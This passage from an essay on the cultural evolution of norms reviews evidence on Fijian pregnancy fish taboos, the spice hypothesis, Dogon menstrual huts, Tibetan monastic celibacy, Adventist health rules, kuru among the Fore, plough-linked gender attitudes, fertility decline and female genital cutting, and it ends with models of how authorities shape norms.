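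The danger there is ciguatera, a poison from tiny reef organisms that accumulates up the food chain in large predatory fish. It can cause diarrhoea and strange skin sensations, occasionally kills, and can harm a fetus or pass into breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58% had been poisoned by seafood at least once. Henrich and Henrich asked mothers in three villages about 17 foods. More than 87% said that pregnant women must not eat rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark or sea turtle, the most toxic items on the list. Hardly anyone mentioned staples such as yams and cassava.

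The researchers then asked 75 women, who had had 269 pregnancies between them, when they had suffered fish poisoning.

| Period of a woman's adult life | Poisonings per year |
|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 0.070 |
| Pregnant | 0.043 |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 |
| Breastfeeding | 0.027 |

On average, the women spent 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. If the taboos caused the whole difference, they prevented about 0.27 poisonings per woman, or roughly one for every four women. The taboos would serve infant survival, and so the mother's fitness, as well as her own health.

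Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that the figures don't prove the taboos were responsible. Almost every woman kept them, so the researchers couldn't compare women who kept the taboos with women who broke them. Pregnant women also avoid fish for other reasons. Many found its smell disgusting in the first three months, which is why the researchers counted the last 28 weeks separately. The breastfeeding figure is harder to explain by the taboos, because women reported fewer taboos and more cravings while breastfeeding than while pregnant, but were poisoned less often. The researchers suggest that women regain some resistance to the toxins after giving birth, in which case the taboos didn't cause all of the reduction in poisoning.

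The study gives better evidence about how the norms spread. Most women had learned the taboos from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Almost a third mentioned elders and almost a quarter mentioned "wise women", while fewer than 5% mentioned their own experience. When the researchers asked villagers to name the wise women, one woman received 60 nominations and 111 people received none. Older women, and those with a reputation for knowing medicinal plants, received more nominations. We would expect this pattern if families pass on the taboos and experts correct them, but the correction works only if the women with the best reputations know more about safe eating.

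The villagers also made mistakes. Some women avoided freshwater eels, which are harmless but look like morays, and these women also agreed less with the rest of the usual list of taboos. Some avoided octopus, and villagers disagreed about whether it was a fish. Such mistakes do little damage where other food is plentiful, so selection would remove them slowly.

It is unclear how many of the women had internalised the taboos, since Fijians expect social or supernatural punishment for breaking one.

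Fiji may also be an unusually favourable case, since the researchers looked for a match between taboos and toxins. Elsewhere the match is often poor. According to *Motivations for food prohibitions during pregnancy and their enforcement mechanisms*, a study from rural Ghana, the foods traditionally forbidden to pregnant women usually don't match medical advice. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* describes South African women who blamed children's ringworm on fish, potatoes and peaches that their mothers had eaten in pregnancy, a link that no research supports.

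Taboos seem to vary with how people live. *Food taboos during pregnancy*, a review of many cultures, reports no such taboos among the Hadza and !Kung, who forage, whereas farmers often forbid foods they think make babies too big to deliver safely. *Antenatal Food Avoidances in Madagascar Suggest an Evolutionary Link* found this fear more often among farmers than fishers, mostly about starchy foods. These differences suggest taboos respond to real dangers, though eating less in pregnancy has its own dangers.

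### Do spices prevent food poisoning?

Henrich and Henrich also cite spices as a cultural defence against disease. In a 1998 paper, Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman analysed more than 4,500 meat recipes from 36 countries and found that cooks in hotter countries used more spices. Meat spoils faster in the heat, and spices such as garlic and oregano kill many bacteria. Families who liked spicy food might therefore have fallen ill less often, which would have helped them survive and pass on their tastes to their children and neighbours. This is more a learned taste than a norm, since few people feel guilty about eating bland food, but the same processes could have produced it.

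In *There is little evidence that spicy food in hot countries is an adaptation to reducing infection risk* (2021), Lindell Bromham and colleagues re-examined the question using 33,750 recipes from 70 cuisines, containing 93 spices. Their main concern was that neighbouring cuisines are not independent. If Thai, Lao and Cambodian cooks all use chilli, they may have adopted it separately or learned to use it from one another. After allowing for shared ancestry and geography, they found that temperature did not explain how much spice people used.

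Spicier cuisines tended to come from places with more foodborne illness, but also from places with more deaths in road accidents, which spices can't prevent. Poorer countries tend to have both spicier food and worse health of many kinds. This removes the main evidence that people in hot countries came to like spices because they protected against foodborne illness, though spices may still have protected some people. It also weakens any argument that a custom must be useful because it is common in places where it would be useful.

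### Menstrual huts and paternity

Among the Dogon of Mali, religious rules seem to promote the fitness of husbands. The indigenous religion requires a menstruating woman to spend five nights in a special hut. Her husband's family can see when she goes, so they know when she is not pregnant and roughly when she conceives. This helps her husband judge whether a child is likely to be his.

*How religion promotes confidence about paternity* (2012) reports a genetic test by Beverly Strassmann and colleagues on 1,706 pairs of Dogon fathers and sons. Some Dogon are Muslim or Christian, often in the same families and villages as followers of the indigenous religion, so the researchers could compare religions without comparing distant places. Under the indigenous religion, 1.3% of sons were not their supposed father's, compared with 2.9% otherwise. The difference was statistically significant, but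 the whole study included only about 31 such sons. Dogon families also choose their religion, and those who leave the indigenous one may differ in other ways. For example, a woman unwilling to spend five nights in a menstrual hut may be more independent in general.

If the huts did cause the difference, they increased the number of sons fathered by the husband by about 16 in every 1,000. This is a small gain in fitness for husbands, but the huts reduce their wives' comfort and privacy. Husbands impose the rule on their wives, many of whom may follow it without having internalised it. The rule may also lower a wife's fitness if having a lover would have given her healthier children or more support.

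Cousin marriage, another Dogon custom, has a similar imbalance. *Fitness consequences of cousin marriage* found that children of first cousins were less likely to survive to adulthood, and that mainly women lost fitness while mainly men gained it. When family members' interests differ, a norm can increase one person's fitness by reducing another's.

### Monks and their brothers

A norm of lifelong celibacy keeps a man from having children, but it might benefit his family. In *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022) studied Amdo Tibetan herders and farmers in western China, where until recently parents often sent a younger son to a monastery when he was about seven to ten years old. A monk doesn't inherit, so his brothers have more land and animals to start a family with.

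Suppose a boy who becomes a monk would otherwise have had two children. His parents are equally related to all their grandchildren, so his celibacy raises their inclusive fitness if it leads his brothers to have more than two extra children between them. The boy is half as closely related to a nephew or niece as to a child of his own, so his own inclusive fitness rises only if his brothers have more than four extra children. Micheletti and colleagues built a fuller model, which included competition with other families, and also found that parents should favour celibacy more often than the boys would.

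In data from 530 households, men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were not monks, and about as many as men with no brothers. Men with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as men without one.

von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, replied that these figures might show the reverse. Two ordinary brothers have twice the average number of children between them. If one becomes a monk and the other has 1.75 times the average, the parents end up with fewer grandchildren. The comparison of fathers also included men with only one son, who seldom send him to a monastery. The critics asked for a comparison limited to fathers with at least two sons, which they could not carry out themselves because the researchers had withheld part of the data to protect the villagers' privacy.

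In *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models*, Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023) compared 236 such fathers. Those with a monk son had about 14% more grandchildren than those without, but the difference was far from statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from 14% fewer to 51% more. The researchers added that if parents had already settled on the best number of monks, fathers with and without monk sons should do equally well. This is correct, but it means that their theory would have fitted either a difference or no difference.

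Their answer about brothers is more persuasive. When neither brother was a monk, firstborn sons averaged 1.08 children and younger brothers 0.45, or about 1.53 between them. Firstborn men whose only younger brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as those whose younger brother was not, which would be about 1.72. By this rough calculation, parents have slightly more grandchildren if the younger son is a monk. But some of the men in the sample were still in their teens or twenties, and younger brothers may not have had their children yet. If they eventually have more than 59% as many as their elder brothers, the gain disappears.

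Comparisons across societies give the idea some support. *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices* (Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace, 2026) examined 352 societies and, unlike the early work on spices, allowed for shared ancestry. Celibacy was more common in monogamous societies and probably in those where people inherit land. Monks were relatively more common where the groom's family paid for the marriage, as we would expect if parents want to avoid that expense. Several of the effects were weak or uncertain, and celibacy also depended heavily on religion and was most common among Buddhists and Christians.

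If the theory is right, the norm raises parents' inclusive fitness. It lowers the monk's own fitness, and nobody in these studies measured whether monks were happier than their brothers. Other relatives may benefit too. *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality* followed older Tibetans for seven years and found a lower death rate among those with a monk in the household, though families that could spare a son may have been better off to begin with. Micheletti and colleagues expect the practice to decline as jobs in town make brothers less dependent on the family's herd. If it declines for that reason, parents' wish for a monk in the family would be changing with their circumstances.

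### Adventist health rules

The Seventh-day Adventist Church, a Protestant denomination, teaches members to look after their bodies as a religious duty. According to *The Role of Religious Involvement*, the doctrine calls for exercise and a vegetarian diet and forbids tobacco and alcohol. An Adventist who feels ashamed to smoke in private has an internalised norm that could lengthen their life.

Researchers followed 34,192 Adventists in California from 1976 to 1988. At age 30, Adventist men could expect to live 7.3 years longer than other white Californian men, and Adventist women 4.4 years longer than other white Californian women. Much of the gap probably came from tobacco. The Adventist Health Study cites an earlier comparison of non-smokers, in which the death rate was 21% lower for Adventist men than for other men, but only 9% lower for Adventist women than for other women.

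A more recent study, *Lower rates of cancer and all-cause mortality in an Adventist cohort* (Fraser, Cosgrove and colleagues, 2020), found a larger difference when comparing Adventists across the United States with non-smokers in census data. Cancer Health reports that the Adventists' death rate was 33% lower after adjustments for age, education, past smoking and other factors.

The strongest doubt about such research is that people who volunteer for health studies tend to be healthier than those who don't. *Event dependent overall survival in the population-based LIFE-Adult-Study* found that participants in a German study died at about half the national rate, although they were not drawn from a particular church. Only 33% of the people invited had taken part. Volunteer bias is less of a problem for the Californian study, which enrolled 75% of eligible Adventists, but people who find the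 church's rules too strict may never join, or may leave.

Belonging to a congregation may itself help people live longer. *Religious service attendance and mortality*, a study from southern Sweden, found a lower death rate among people who went to religious services, but the association was no longer significant after accounting for other social activities. Comparing Adventists with each other can help separate the effect of following the church's rules from the effect of belonging. Among church members in California, differences in diet, exercise, weight, smoking and hormone therapy accounted for up to ten years of life expectancy. Even this comparison can mislead. Hormone therapy after the menopause appeared beneficial, probably because healthier women were more likely to take it, but a large randomised trial later found that it did not lower women's overall death rate.

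The rule against smoking still very likely saved many Adventists' lives, because the evidence that smoking kills does not depend on data from Adventists. The norm helps people survive and probably improves their welfare. It has less effect on fitness, since most of the extra years come after people have finished having children.

The rules are also an example of deliberate reform. Ellen White, one of the church's founders, began teaching them in 1863 after what she described as a vision, almost a century before medical research established that smoking causes lung cancer. But she also condemned pepper, mustard and other spices as harmful. Her followers had no good way to tell which of these warnings was correct, so an equally confident reformer who happened to be wrong could have taught them to avoid healthy foods such as vegetables.

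### When does tradition deserve trust?

A norm that worked for one generation is a good guide for the next only if conditions stay similar. Suppose that the best way to live changes between one generation and the next with probability *v*. People can either work out the best way for themselves, which uses up a fraction *k* of the benefit of getting it right, or copy a random member of the previous generation for nothing. Let *x* be the share of people who copy, and *q* the chance that a copier gets it right. A copier is right only if conditions have not changed and the person they copied was right, so over many generations, on average,

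q = (1 − v) · [(1 − x) + xq].

Copying and working things out are equally good when q = 1 − k. Substituting this into the equation gives the share of people who should end up following tradition:

x = (k − v) / [k(1 − v)].

The table shows the result when working things out uses up 40% of the benefit.

| Chance that conditions change in a generation | Share of people who follow tradition |
|---|---|
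| 5% | 92% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 30% | 36% |
| 40% or more | None |

The economists Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested this prediction in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021). They used climate reconstructions to measure how much the average temperature varied from one 20-year generation to the next, between the years 500 and 1900, in the places where different peoples' ancestors had lived. In international surveys, people whose ancestors had lived in more variable climates said that tradition mattered less to them. Customs such as polygamy and cousin marriage had also persisted less in their societies.

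Present-day differences between countries might explain those results, so Giuliano and Nunn also compared people living in the same country. Among the children of immigrants to the United States, those with ancestors from more variable climates were more likely to marry outside their ancestral group and less likely to speak its language at home. Indigenous people in the United States and Canada whose ancestors had lived with more variable climates were also less likely to speak their traditional language. Although climate records for the distant past are rough, and temperature is only one of the conditions that affect whether a custom works, several quite different tests produced consistent results.

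Giuliano and Nunn measured how much people respect tradition, not how well it serves them. In the simple model above, people who follow tradition do no better on average than those who work things out for themselves, as the anthropologist Alan Rogers pointed out in 1988. As more people copy, fewer check whether the old ways still work, until copying loses its advantage. A tradition's popularity is therefore weak evidence that people benefit from it.

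A better reason to trust an inherited value is that the conditions that made it useful still hold. Ciguatera is as dangerous on Yasawa Island now as it was in the 1930s, when an anthropologist recorded similar taboos at the other end of Fiji. A Fijian woman has good reason to listen to her grandmother about moray eels. She has less reason to follow her grandmother's views on how many children to have or whether girls need schooling, because child mortality and the work available to women have changed greatly since her grandmother was young.

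People may not adjust their trust so carefully. If respect for tradition passes from parents to children, as the results for immigrants' children suggest, it can itself become outdated. A family whose ancestors lived for centuries in a stable climate may keep deferring to its elders in a city where most of what the elders learned no longer applies.

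## Why do harmful internalised norms persist?

In *Sick Societies* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Edgerton accused many of his colleagues of assuming that a custom must be useful because people keep it. He gave three definitions of maladaptation, which Bertonneau quotes in *Robert Edgerton's 'Sick Societies' (1992) Revisited* (2009). A belief or institution is maladaptive if it causes a population or its culture to die out, makes so many people dissatisfied that their society may not last, or damages people's health so badly that they can't meet their own needs or keep their society going.

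These definitions would exclude a norm that made everybody slightly worse off for a thousand years. They best fit customs that destroy themselves. One of Edgerton's examples is the Oneida Community, a commune in New York State that forbade lasting emotional attachments, even between mothers and their children. It survived only from 1848 to 1879. But Edgerton also held that every society keeps some practices that harm at least some of its members, and these are the practices whose persistence needs explaining.

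The anthropologist David Kertzer, reviewing the book for *The Washington Post*, objected that Edgerton often chose examples that weren't typical of small societies. A collection of bad customs can prove that harmful norms exist, but not that they are common. Some of the customs may also have benefits that Edgerton missed. For example, someone who knew nothing about ciguatera would think the taboos that lead pregnant women in Fiji to turn down good fish were harmful. How to rule out a hidden benefit depends on what keeps the norm going.

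### Punishment, conformity and kuru

Punishment can keep almost any rule in force if people also punish those who fail to punish, as Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed mathematically in 1992. Suppose every household in a village must burn ten sacks of grain a year, and the neighbours take thirty sacks from any household that refuses. Refusing leaves a household twenty sacks worse off than obeying. Even a neighbour who thinks the rule absurd has a reason to help collect the thirty sacks, because he would lose thirty of his own if he declined. As long as everybody obeys, nobody has to punish anyone, so maintaining the threat takes almost no effort. These incentives are the same whether or not burning grain does any good, so a harmful rule can persist as easily as a useful one.

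Teaching by elders can also maintain a norm that disadvantages the people who follow it, whether the norm helps or harms the group. *The Puzzle of Prosociality* (Gintis, 2001) applies the same model to altruism, wasteful rituals and mistaken remedies for illness or crop failure.

Thousands of the Fore, a people of the Papua New Guinea highlands, died because of a mistaken explanation of illness. The Fore used to eat their dead relatives. *Mortuary rites of the South Fore and kuru* recounts that early researchers thought they did so mainly for the taste. *Cultural factors that affected the spatial and temporal epidemiology of kuru* (Whitfield, Pako and colleagues, 2017) describes the practice as a religious rite, performed out of love and respect to help free the dead person's spirit. Women and children did most of the eating.

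Around the start of the twentieth century, somebody in the nearby village of Uwami probably developed a rare brain disease that arises spontaneously. The disease is caused by prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. Relatives who ate the body caught it, and passed it on when other relatives ate them after they died. Kuru, as the disease is called, was always fatal. *Understanding kuru* (Lindenbaum, 2008) puts the deaths between 1957 and 1977 at about 2,500, most of them adult women. In a 1962 sample of 125 men over 21 from one community, 63 had no living wife and 10 had never married.

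Several neighbouring peoples also ate their dead, at first including those who had died of kuru. They then concluded that kuru was contagious and stopped eating its victims, and the disease faded out among them. More than 80% of all cases were among the Fore, who blamed sorcerers and kept eating kuru victims. The Fore already refused to eat people who had died of dysentery or leprosy, so this rule would have protected them if they had thought of kuru as the same sort of illness.

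Conformity helps to explain how different communities treated their dead. Whitfield and colleagues found that people who spoke the same language mostly had the same practices, but that border villages often followed their neighbours. Most of the Gimi did not eat kuru victims, but Gimi villages on the Fore border did, and far more of their people died of the disease. These villagers also married into Fore families and attended Fore funerals, which would have exposed some of them even if their own villages had not eaten the dead.

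Among the South Fore, who ate their dead, punishment seems to have mattered much less than internalisation in sustaining the custom. They hid bodies and went on eating them until the mid-1950s, although by then the colonial government opposed the custom and could jail people who broke its laws. Many of those who kept the custom despite this pressure had probably internalised a duty to the dead.

It was hard for the South Fore to learn from experience that eating their dead was harmful, because people typically fell ill years after the funeral, and in some cases more than 50 years after. The custom may also have done no harm for a long time before kuru, because the spontaneous form of the disease strikes only one or two people per million each year. In a population of 7,000, the size of the South Fore in the early 1960s, that rate would produce an average of one case every 70 to 140 years.

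Eating the dead might have had a benefit that outweighed the disease. The anthropologist Ronald Berndt suggested that people lacked protein, and *sick societies*, a reader's notes on Edgerton's book, reports Edgerton's view that women and children ate the dead because men kept the other meat for themselves. But the neighbours gave up only the bodies of kuru victims, so they kept most of whatever food or comfort the custom provided and still escaped the epidemic. Officials and missionaries suppressed the custom in the 1950s without suspecting any link to kuru. Nobody born after 1959 developed the disease, and the population grew quickly. However, health care improved and warfare stopped in the same period, so the growth doesn't show that the lost food was unimportant.

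Kuru also allows a rare comparison between cultural and genetic change. In one of the worst-affected valleys, some families carry a variant of the prion protein gene that protects completely against the disease. Selection strongly favoured the variant, but it remained too rare and local to affect the course of the epidemic. The neighbouring peoples had protected themselves far sooner by changing a rule. This supports Gintis's claim that culture can adapt faster than genes, although the Fore had the same opportunity and did not take it.

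Discussion did not correct the Fore's mistake about the cause of kuru either. Between November 1962 and March 1963, after they had stopped eating the dead, many communities held public meetings about whether sorcery or sickness caused the disease. They knew that the government's investigators called it a sickness, but they understood "sickness" as an illness that angry spirits or neighbours might have sent, and speakers repeatedly called for sorcerers to show restraint. People can reconsider a norm only in light of explanations they find believable.

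### Attitudes that outlasted the plough

A norm may begin as a sensible response to local conditions and persist after those conditions change. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup suggested that this had happened with beliefs about women's work. Ploughing takes a strong upper body and is harder than hoeing to combine with looking after small children. Where farmers used ploughs, men therefore did most of the work in the fields while women worked in and around the home, and people came to regard this arrangement as right and natural.

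Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested the idea in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013). They linked ethnographic records of how people's ancestors farmed to present-day surveys and statistics. People whose ancestors used the plough were more likely to agree that men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, and that men make better political leaders. In countries with a history of ploughing, fewer women worked outside the home, owned firms or sat in parliament.

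Societies that already kept women at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough. To address this possibility, the researchers looked at which crops the land suited. Wheat, barley and rye benefit more from the plough than sorghum and millet do, because they reward farmers who can prepare a large area quickly. Land suited to wheat, barley and rye predicted both ploughing and unequal attitudes. This is convincing evidence that the plough shaped attitudes only if the land did not affect them in some other way, such as by supporting early states with their own laws about women.

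The children of immigrants provide separate evidence. In the United States, daughters of immigrants from countries with a history of ploughing were less likely to work than daughters of other immigrants. Both groups lived under the same laws and could look for the same jobs, and hardly any of them had ever needed to plough a field.

Harmful norms can last a long time when parents teach them to their children. If nine in ten children in each generation keep their parents' view of women's work, and nobody else adopts it, almost half of the descendants will still hold it after seven generations, or about 175 years. Neighbours, schools and laws that reflect the same view would slow the decline further.

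The old view might still bring some benefit that outsiders overlook. Where childcare is expensive, for example, a family may do well if one parent stays at home. But that benefit should be just as large for a neighbouring family whose ancestors used hoes. If attitudes depend more on how a family's ancestors farmed than on its present situation, the value is probably left over from the past. A benefit could still come from within the immigrant community, if a woman who works has more trouble finding a husband there. Comparing women who expect to marry within the community with those who don't could test this.

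Whether these attitudes are harmful also depends on whether we measure welfare or fitness. They reduce the welfare of a woman who wants a career and feels guilty about pursuing one. They could either lower her fitness or raise it, since she may have more children if she stays at home.

An old value can also seem more widespread than it is. Gavrilets and colleagues discuss "pluralistic ignorance", in which people wrongly believe that their private opinion is unusual. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found an example among young married men in Saudi Arabia. Most of the men privately thought that women should be able to work outside the home, but they underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23% to 32%. Correcting a false belief about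 other people was enough to change what some men did, so those men had been complying with a norm they had not internalised. The same information would do little to change men who believed that wives ought to stay at home.

### Fewer children, better-placed grandchildren

The fall in family size is probably the clearest case of culture leading people away from reproduction. According to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, European mothers typically had more than five children in the later nineteenth century and fewer than three by about 1970. Animals are expected to have more young when resources are plentiful, but families shrank while living standards rose.

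Evolutionary researchers disagree about why fertility has declined. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares several explanations. A familiar one is that modern contraception lets people satisfy their evolved desire for sex without having children. Another is that parents want their children to have valuable skills. Where wages depend on education, parents can usefully spend almost any amount on each child, so they have fewer children.

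Neither explanation requires an internalised norm, but a norm of having small families could also spread. In the 1980s, Boyd and Richerson suggested how. People who put off having children have more time to study, so they more often become teachers, officials and others whom young people admire. Suppose 100 couples favour small families and have two children each, while another 100 favour larger families and have three each. If every child adopted its parents' view, the share who favour small families would fall from 50% to 40% in a generation. But if teachers and other admired adults won over one in four of the 300 children from larger families, the share would rise to 55%. Winning over one in six would keep it at 50%.

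The Amish, a Protestant group in North America, are an exception. They run most of their own schools, end formal education at about 14 and limit contact with outsiders. They still have large families, and their population has doubled roughly every 20 years. We would expect this if teaching by people outside the family and church spreads the preference for fewer children, though the Amish differ from their neighbours in many other ways.

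A small family might still increase fitness in the long run if its children were richer and better educated and went on to have more children themselves. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that many early evolutionary studies of low fertility explored this possibility in theory without examining people's behaviour. Counting descendants over several generations would test it.

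In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society* (2012), Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson followed 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, along with their children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren. Descendants of people who had few children did better at school, were more likely to go to university and earned more. The advantage was largest in families that were already well off. But these descendants did not have more children themselves, so people who had few children also had fewer great-grandchildren.

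Ambitious parents may both have fewer children and push them harder, which could explain the results about status. Lawson, Makoli and Goodman (2013), in *Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success*, studied more than 10,000 people from the same years and adjusted for their parents' characteristics, but no adjustment can capture ambition completely. The result about the number of descendants is more secure. Two siblings would each need to have twice as many children as their four cousins to produce as many grandchildren, and nothing close to that happened.

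Having fewer births can raise fitness in harsher conditions. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* used church records from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland to count the grandchildren of women of different social ranks. In landless families, each further birth added less to a woman's long-term reproductive success, because fewer of her children survived to have children themselves. Landowning families showed no such decline. A norm of limiting births would therefore have reduced a poor Finnish family's fitness much less than it reduced a Swedish family's a century later.

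The hidden benefit could still be that wealth protects a family line in rare disasters. James Boone and Karen Kessler made a similar argument in 1999. Four generations of peaceful Swedish history can't rule this out, but the disaster would have to be extreme. If one line has half as many children per person as another in each of three generations, it ends up with an eighth as many members. For the smaller line to have more survivors, its members would have to be more than eight times as likely to survive the disaster.

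Fertility decline is harmful only as measured by fitness. Many parents have fewer children because they think they and their children will live better, and the Swedish evidence suggests they are often right about the children.

### Female genital cutting

Norms can also damage people's health and welfare while bringing them reproductive success. Female genital cutting means removing part or all of a girl's external genitals, or injuring them, for non-medical reasons. It can cause severe pain, bleeding, infection and difficult births. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that more than 230 million living girls and women had undergone it.

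Parents who have their daughters cut generally believe they are doing right by them. *Female Genital Mutilation in Infants and Young Girls* (Plo, Asse and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 409 mothers at a hospital in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, and recorded reasons for cutting that included virginity, chastity and cleanliness.

In 1996 the political scientist Gerry Mackie proposed that families who practised female genital cutting were trapped in a convention. If most men's families expect a bride to have been cut, parents who refuse put their daughter's marriage at risk, even if everybody would prefer to stop. Suppose cutting harms a girl by 3 units, and being uncut harms her prospects by 10 units multiplied by the share of families who cut. Parents will then choose cutting only if more than 30% of other families do, so above that share the practice spreads to everyone, and below it the practice disappears.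 Mackie compared it to foot-binding in China, which collapsed within a generation after families began joining associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Many campaigns against cutting have since organised public pledges.

If Mackie is right, we would expect either nearly all or nearly none of the girls in a community to be cut. In *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (2015), Charles Efferson and colleagues tested this in 45 communities in Sudan. Parents might not answer truthfully, so the researchers recorded which girls starting school had henna on their feet. By local custom, a girl's feet are painted with henna when she is cut, usually shortly before she starts school. The rates varied smoothly across communities, with no gap between high and low, and many communities included both families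 who cut their daughters and families who didn't.

This is strong evidence against a single tipping point for every family, but weaker evidence against marriage having any influence. Parents may differ in how much they fear for their daughter's marriage prospects, so the threshold would vary between families, and they may look for husbands among relatives in other villages. In either case, persuading a third of a community to make a pledge may not lead the rest to follow.

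Janet Howard and Mhairi Gibson reported in 2017 that female genital cutting is associated with higher evolutionary fitness in some groups. In health surveys from five West African countries, cut women had more surviving children than uncut women in ethnic groups where most women had been cut, but fewer in groups where cutting was rare. Girls were also more likely to be cut if a larger share of the women in their ethnic group had been.

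Howard and Gibson think that women who conform may marry better and receive more help from other women. If so, the benefit would last only as long as other people were attached to the norm, but the injury would remain even if they abandoned it. The Fijian taboos, by contrast, would protect a woman from poisoning even if nobody else kept them.

The difference in surviving children may also have another cause. Women from traditional families are more likely to follow their group's practice on cutting, and they may also want more children. Comparing sisters who grew up in the same home but differed in whether they were cut would help separate these explanations. Following a group as it gives up the practice would also help, because if acceptance by the group causes the difference, uncut women's disadvantage should shrink and then reverse.

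The practice has become less common among girls under 15 in much of Africa, according to estimates cited in *Factors associated with infibulation among girls who underwent female genital mutilation*.

| Region | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 71.4% (1995) | 8.0% (2016) |
| North Africa | 57.7% (1990) | 14.1% (2015) |
| West Africa | 73.6% (1996) | 25.4% (2017) |

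The true declines may be smaller, because some of the girls were still young enough to be cut later, the surveys did not cover the same countries each year, and parents may hide cutting where it is illegal.

It is hard to tell how much campaigns contributed. In a 2012 review, Rigmor Berg and Eva Denison found only eight controlled studies of efforts to prevent female genital cutting, all with weak methods. A later experiment in Sudan, by Sonja Vogt, Efferson and others, was more rigorous but measured only attitudes. The researchers made films about an extended family whose members disagree over whether to cut their girls. The films made viewers more favourable towards uncut girls, and the effect was relatively persistent for one film that combined arguments about values and marriage. Because the films showed Sudanese people disagreeing with each other, viewers had less reason to see them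 as foreign interference.

Campaigners can also appeal to something that people already want. *Beyond the Sociocultural Rhetoric* reports that a grandfather in Conakry, Guinea, said the main argument that had persuaded people was that cutting makes women sterile. That argument changes what people believe about cutting but not their desire for grandchildren. It may also fail if people notice that the cut women around them have children. Nearly all women in Guinea have been cut, and Howard and Gibson's results suggest that in such places cut women have at least as many surviving children as uncut women. A campaign about the pain and injury that cutting causes would be easier to defend, though it may persuade fewer people.

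### When an authority wants something else

Rulers, priests and employers can teach norms that mainly benefit themselves. Gavrilets, in *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas* (2021), modelled how people respond to such pressure. Each person chooses how much effort, x, to put into some task, and tries to maximise

U(x) = π − ½A₁(x − y)² − ½A₂(x − n)² − ½A₃(x − e)² − ½A₄(x − G)².

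Here π is the material payoff. The second term is the discomfort of departing from one's personal norm, y, the effort the person thinks is right. The third is the expected disapproval of peers, who the person believes favour an effort of n. The fourth is the discomfort of departing from e, the effort the person expects peers to make. The last is the penalty or shame for departing from G, the effort the authority demands. The weights A₁ to A₄ differ between people.

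After each round, people adjust their personal norms:

new y = y + c₁(x − y) + c₂(X − y) + c₃(G − y),

where X is the average effort of their peers. They come to approve more of what they have just done, of what others do and of what the authority demands. Their beliefs about other people shift in similar ways.

Without an authority, average behaviour settles near the level that gives people the highest material payoff, and they come to think that level is right. An authority moves both behaviour and norms towards its own target. For example, a household might do best by giving 10 days' work a year to the irrigation canals, while a ruler who profits from the canals wants 20. If we leave out the two terms for peers, weight material payoff, personal norm and authority equally in the choice of effort, and weight the three influences on the personal norm equally, the household ends up working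 almost 16 days. It also partly internalises the ruler's demand, coming to think it ought to work about 17 days.

Pressure from above can also backfire. For example, five families fish in the same lake. If the other four each fish for e hours a week, a family does best to fish for 30 − 2e hours, because there is more to catch when the others fish less. Left alone, they all fish for 10 hours, although their total catch, after allowing for effort, would be larger if they all fished for 6. The village head now urges everyone to fish for only 6. If a family believes this has persuaded the others to fish for 8 hours each, it does best to fish for 14.

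The family will soon see that the others haven't cut back. But in Gavrilets's model, the authority's message still influences what people expect, so their expectations settle between what they see and what the authority demands. The table assumes that the message has a quarter of the influence on expectations, and leaves out personal norms and peer pressure.

| Weight of shame or punishment (A₄) | Hours each family fishes |
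|---|---|
| 0 (the message changes expectations only) | 10.8 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 9.4 |

The campaign makes overfishing worse unless the village head can also make people ashamed or afraid to exceed the limit. People in larger groups have more opportunity to exploit the restraint they expect from others, so the pressure has to be stronger. In Gavrilets's simulations of 20 people sharing a resource, members took more when an authority asked them to take the amount that was best for the group. Such requests could also backfire in two of the other games he studied, but in several others people moved in the direction the authority wanted.

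Real campaigns can also backfire because people resent being told what to do. In 1956 the council of elders in Meru, Kenya, banned female genital cutting. According to the historian Lynn Thomas, many adolescent girls responded by cutting one another, and over the next three years the courts charged more than 2,400 people with defying the ban. The girls do not seem to have been exploiting anyone's restraint, so Gavrilets's explanation for overfishing doesn't fit them.

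An authority's motives are a poor guide to whether its norms do harm. Colonial officials suppressed cannibalism among the Fore because they considered it a perversion, and they ended an epidemic they did not understand. A better guide is whether people keep following a norm after the authority loses its power or stops promoting it. In Gavrilets's model, people would keep working 16 days on the canals only if that benefited them most, and would otherwise drift back towards 10. But the model assumes that people know what benefits them most. The Fore did not know what was killing them, and without the officials' pressure they might have gone on eating their dead for much longer.

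## How far can socialisation change what people want?

In 1961 Dennis Wrong complained that when sociologists called a norm "internalised", they often meant that people both approved of it and obeyed it. That usage leaves out anyone who believes in a rule, breaks it and feels guilty. Wrong was criticising answers like Parsons's to Hobbes's question of how people become open to social control. He argued that if people did nothing but absorb norms and seek approval, nobody would be hard to control and Hobbes's question would not arise. Wrong preferred Freud's view of people as social but never fully socialised. Almost everyone becomes human through contact with others, but no society completely moulds its members to its own values.

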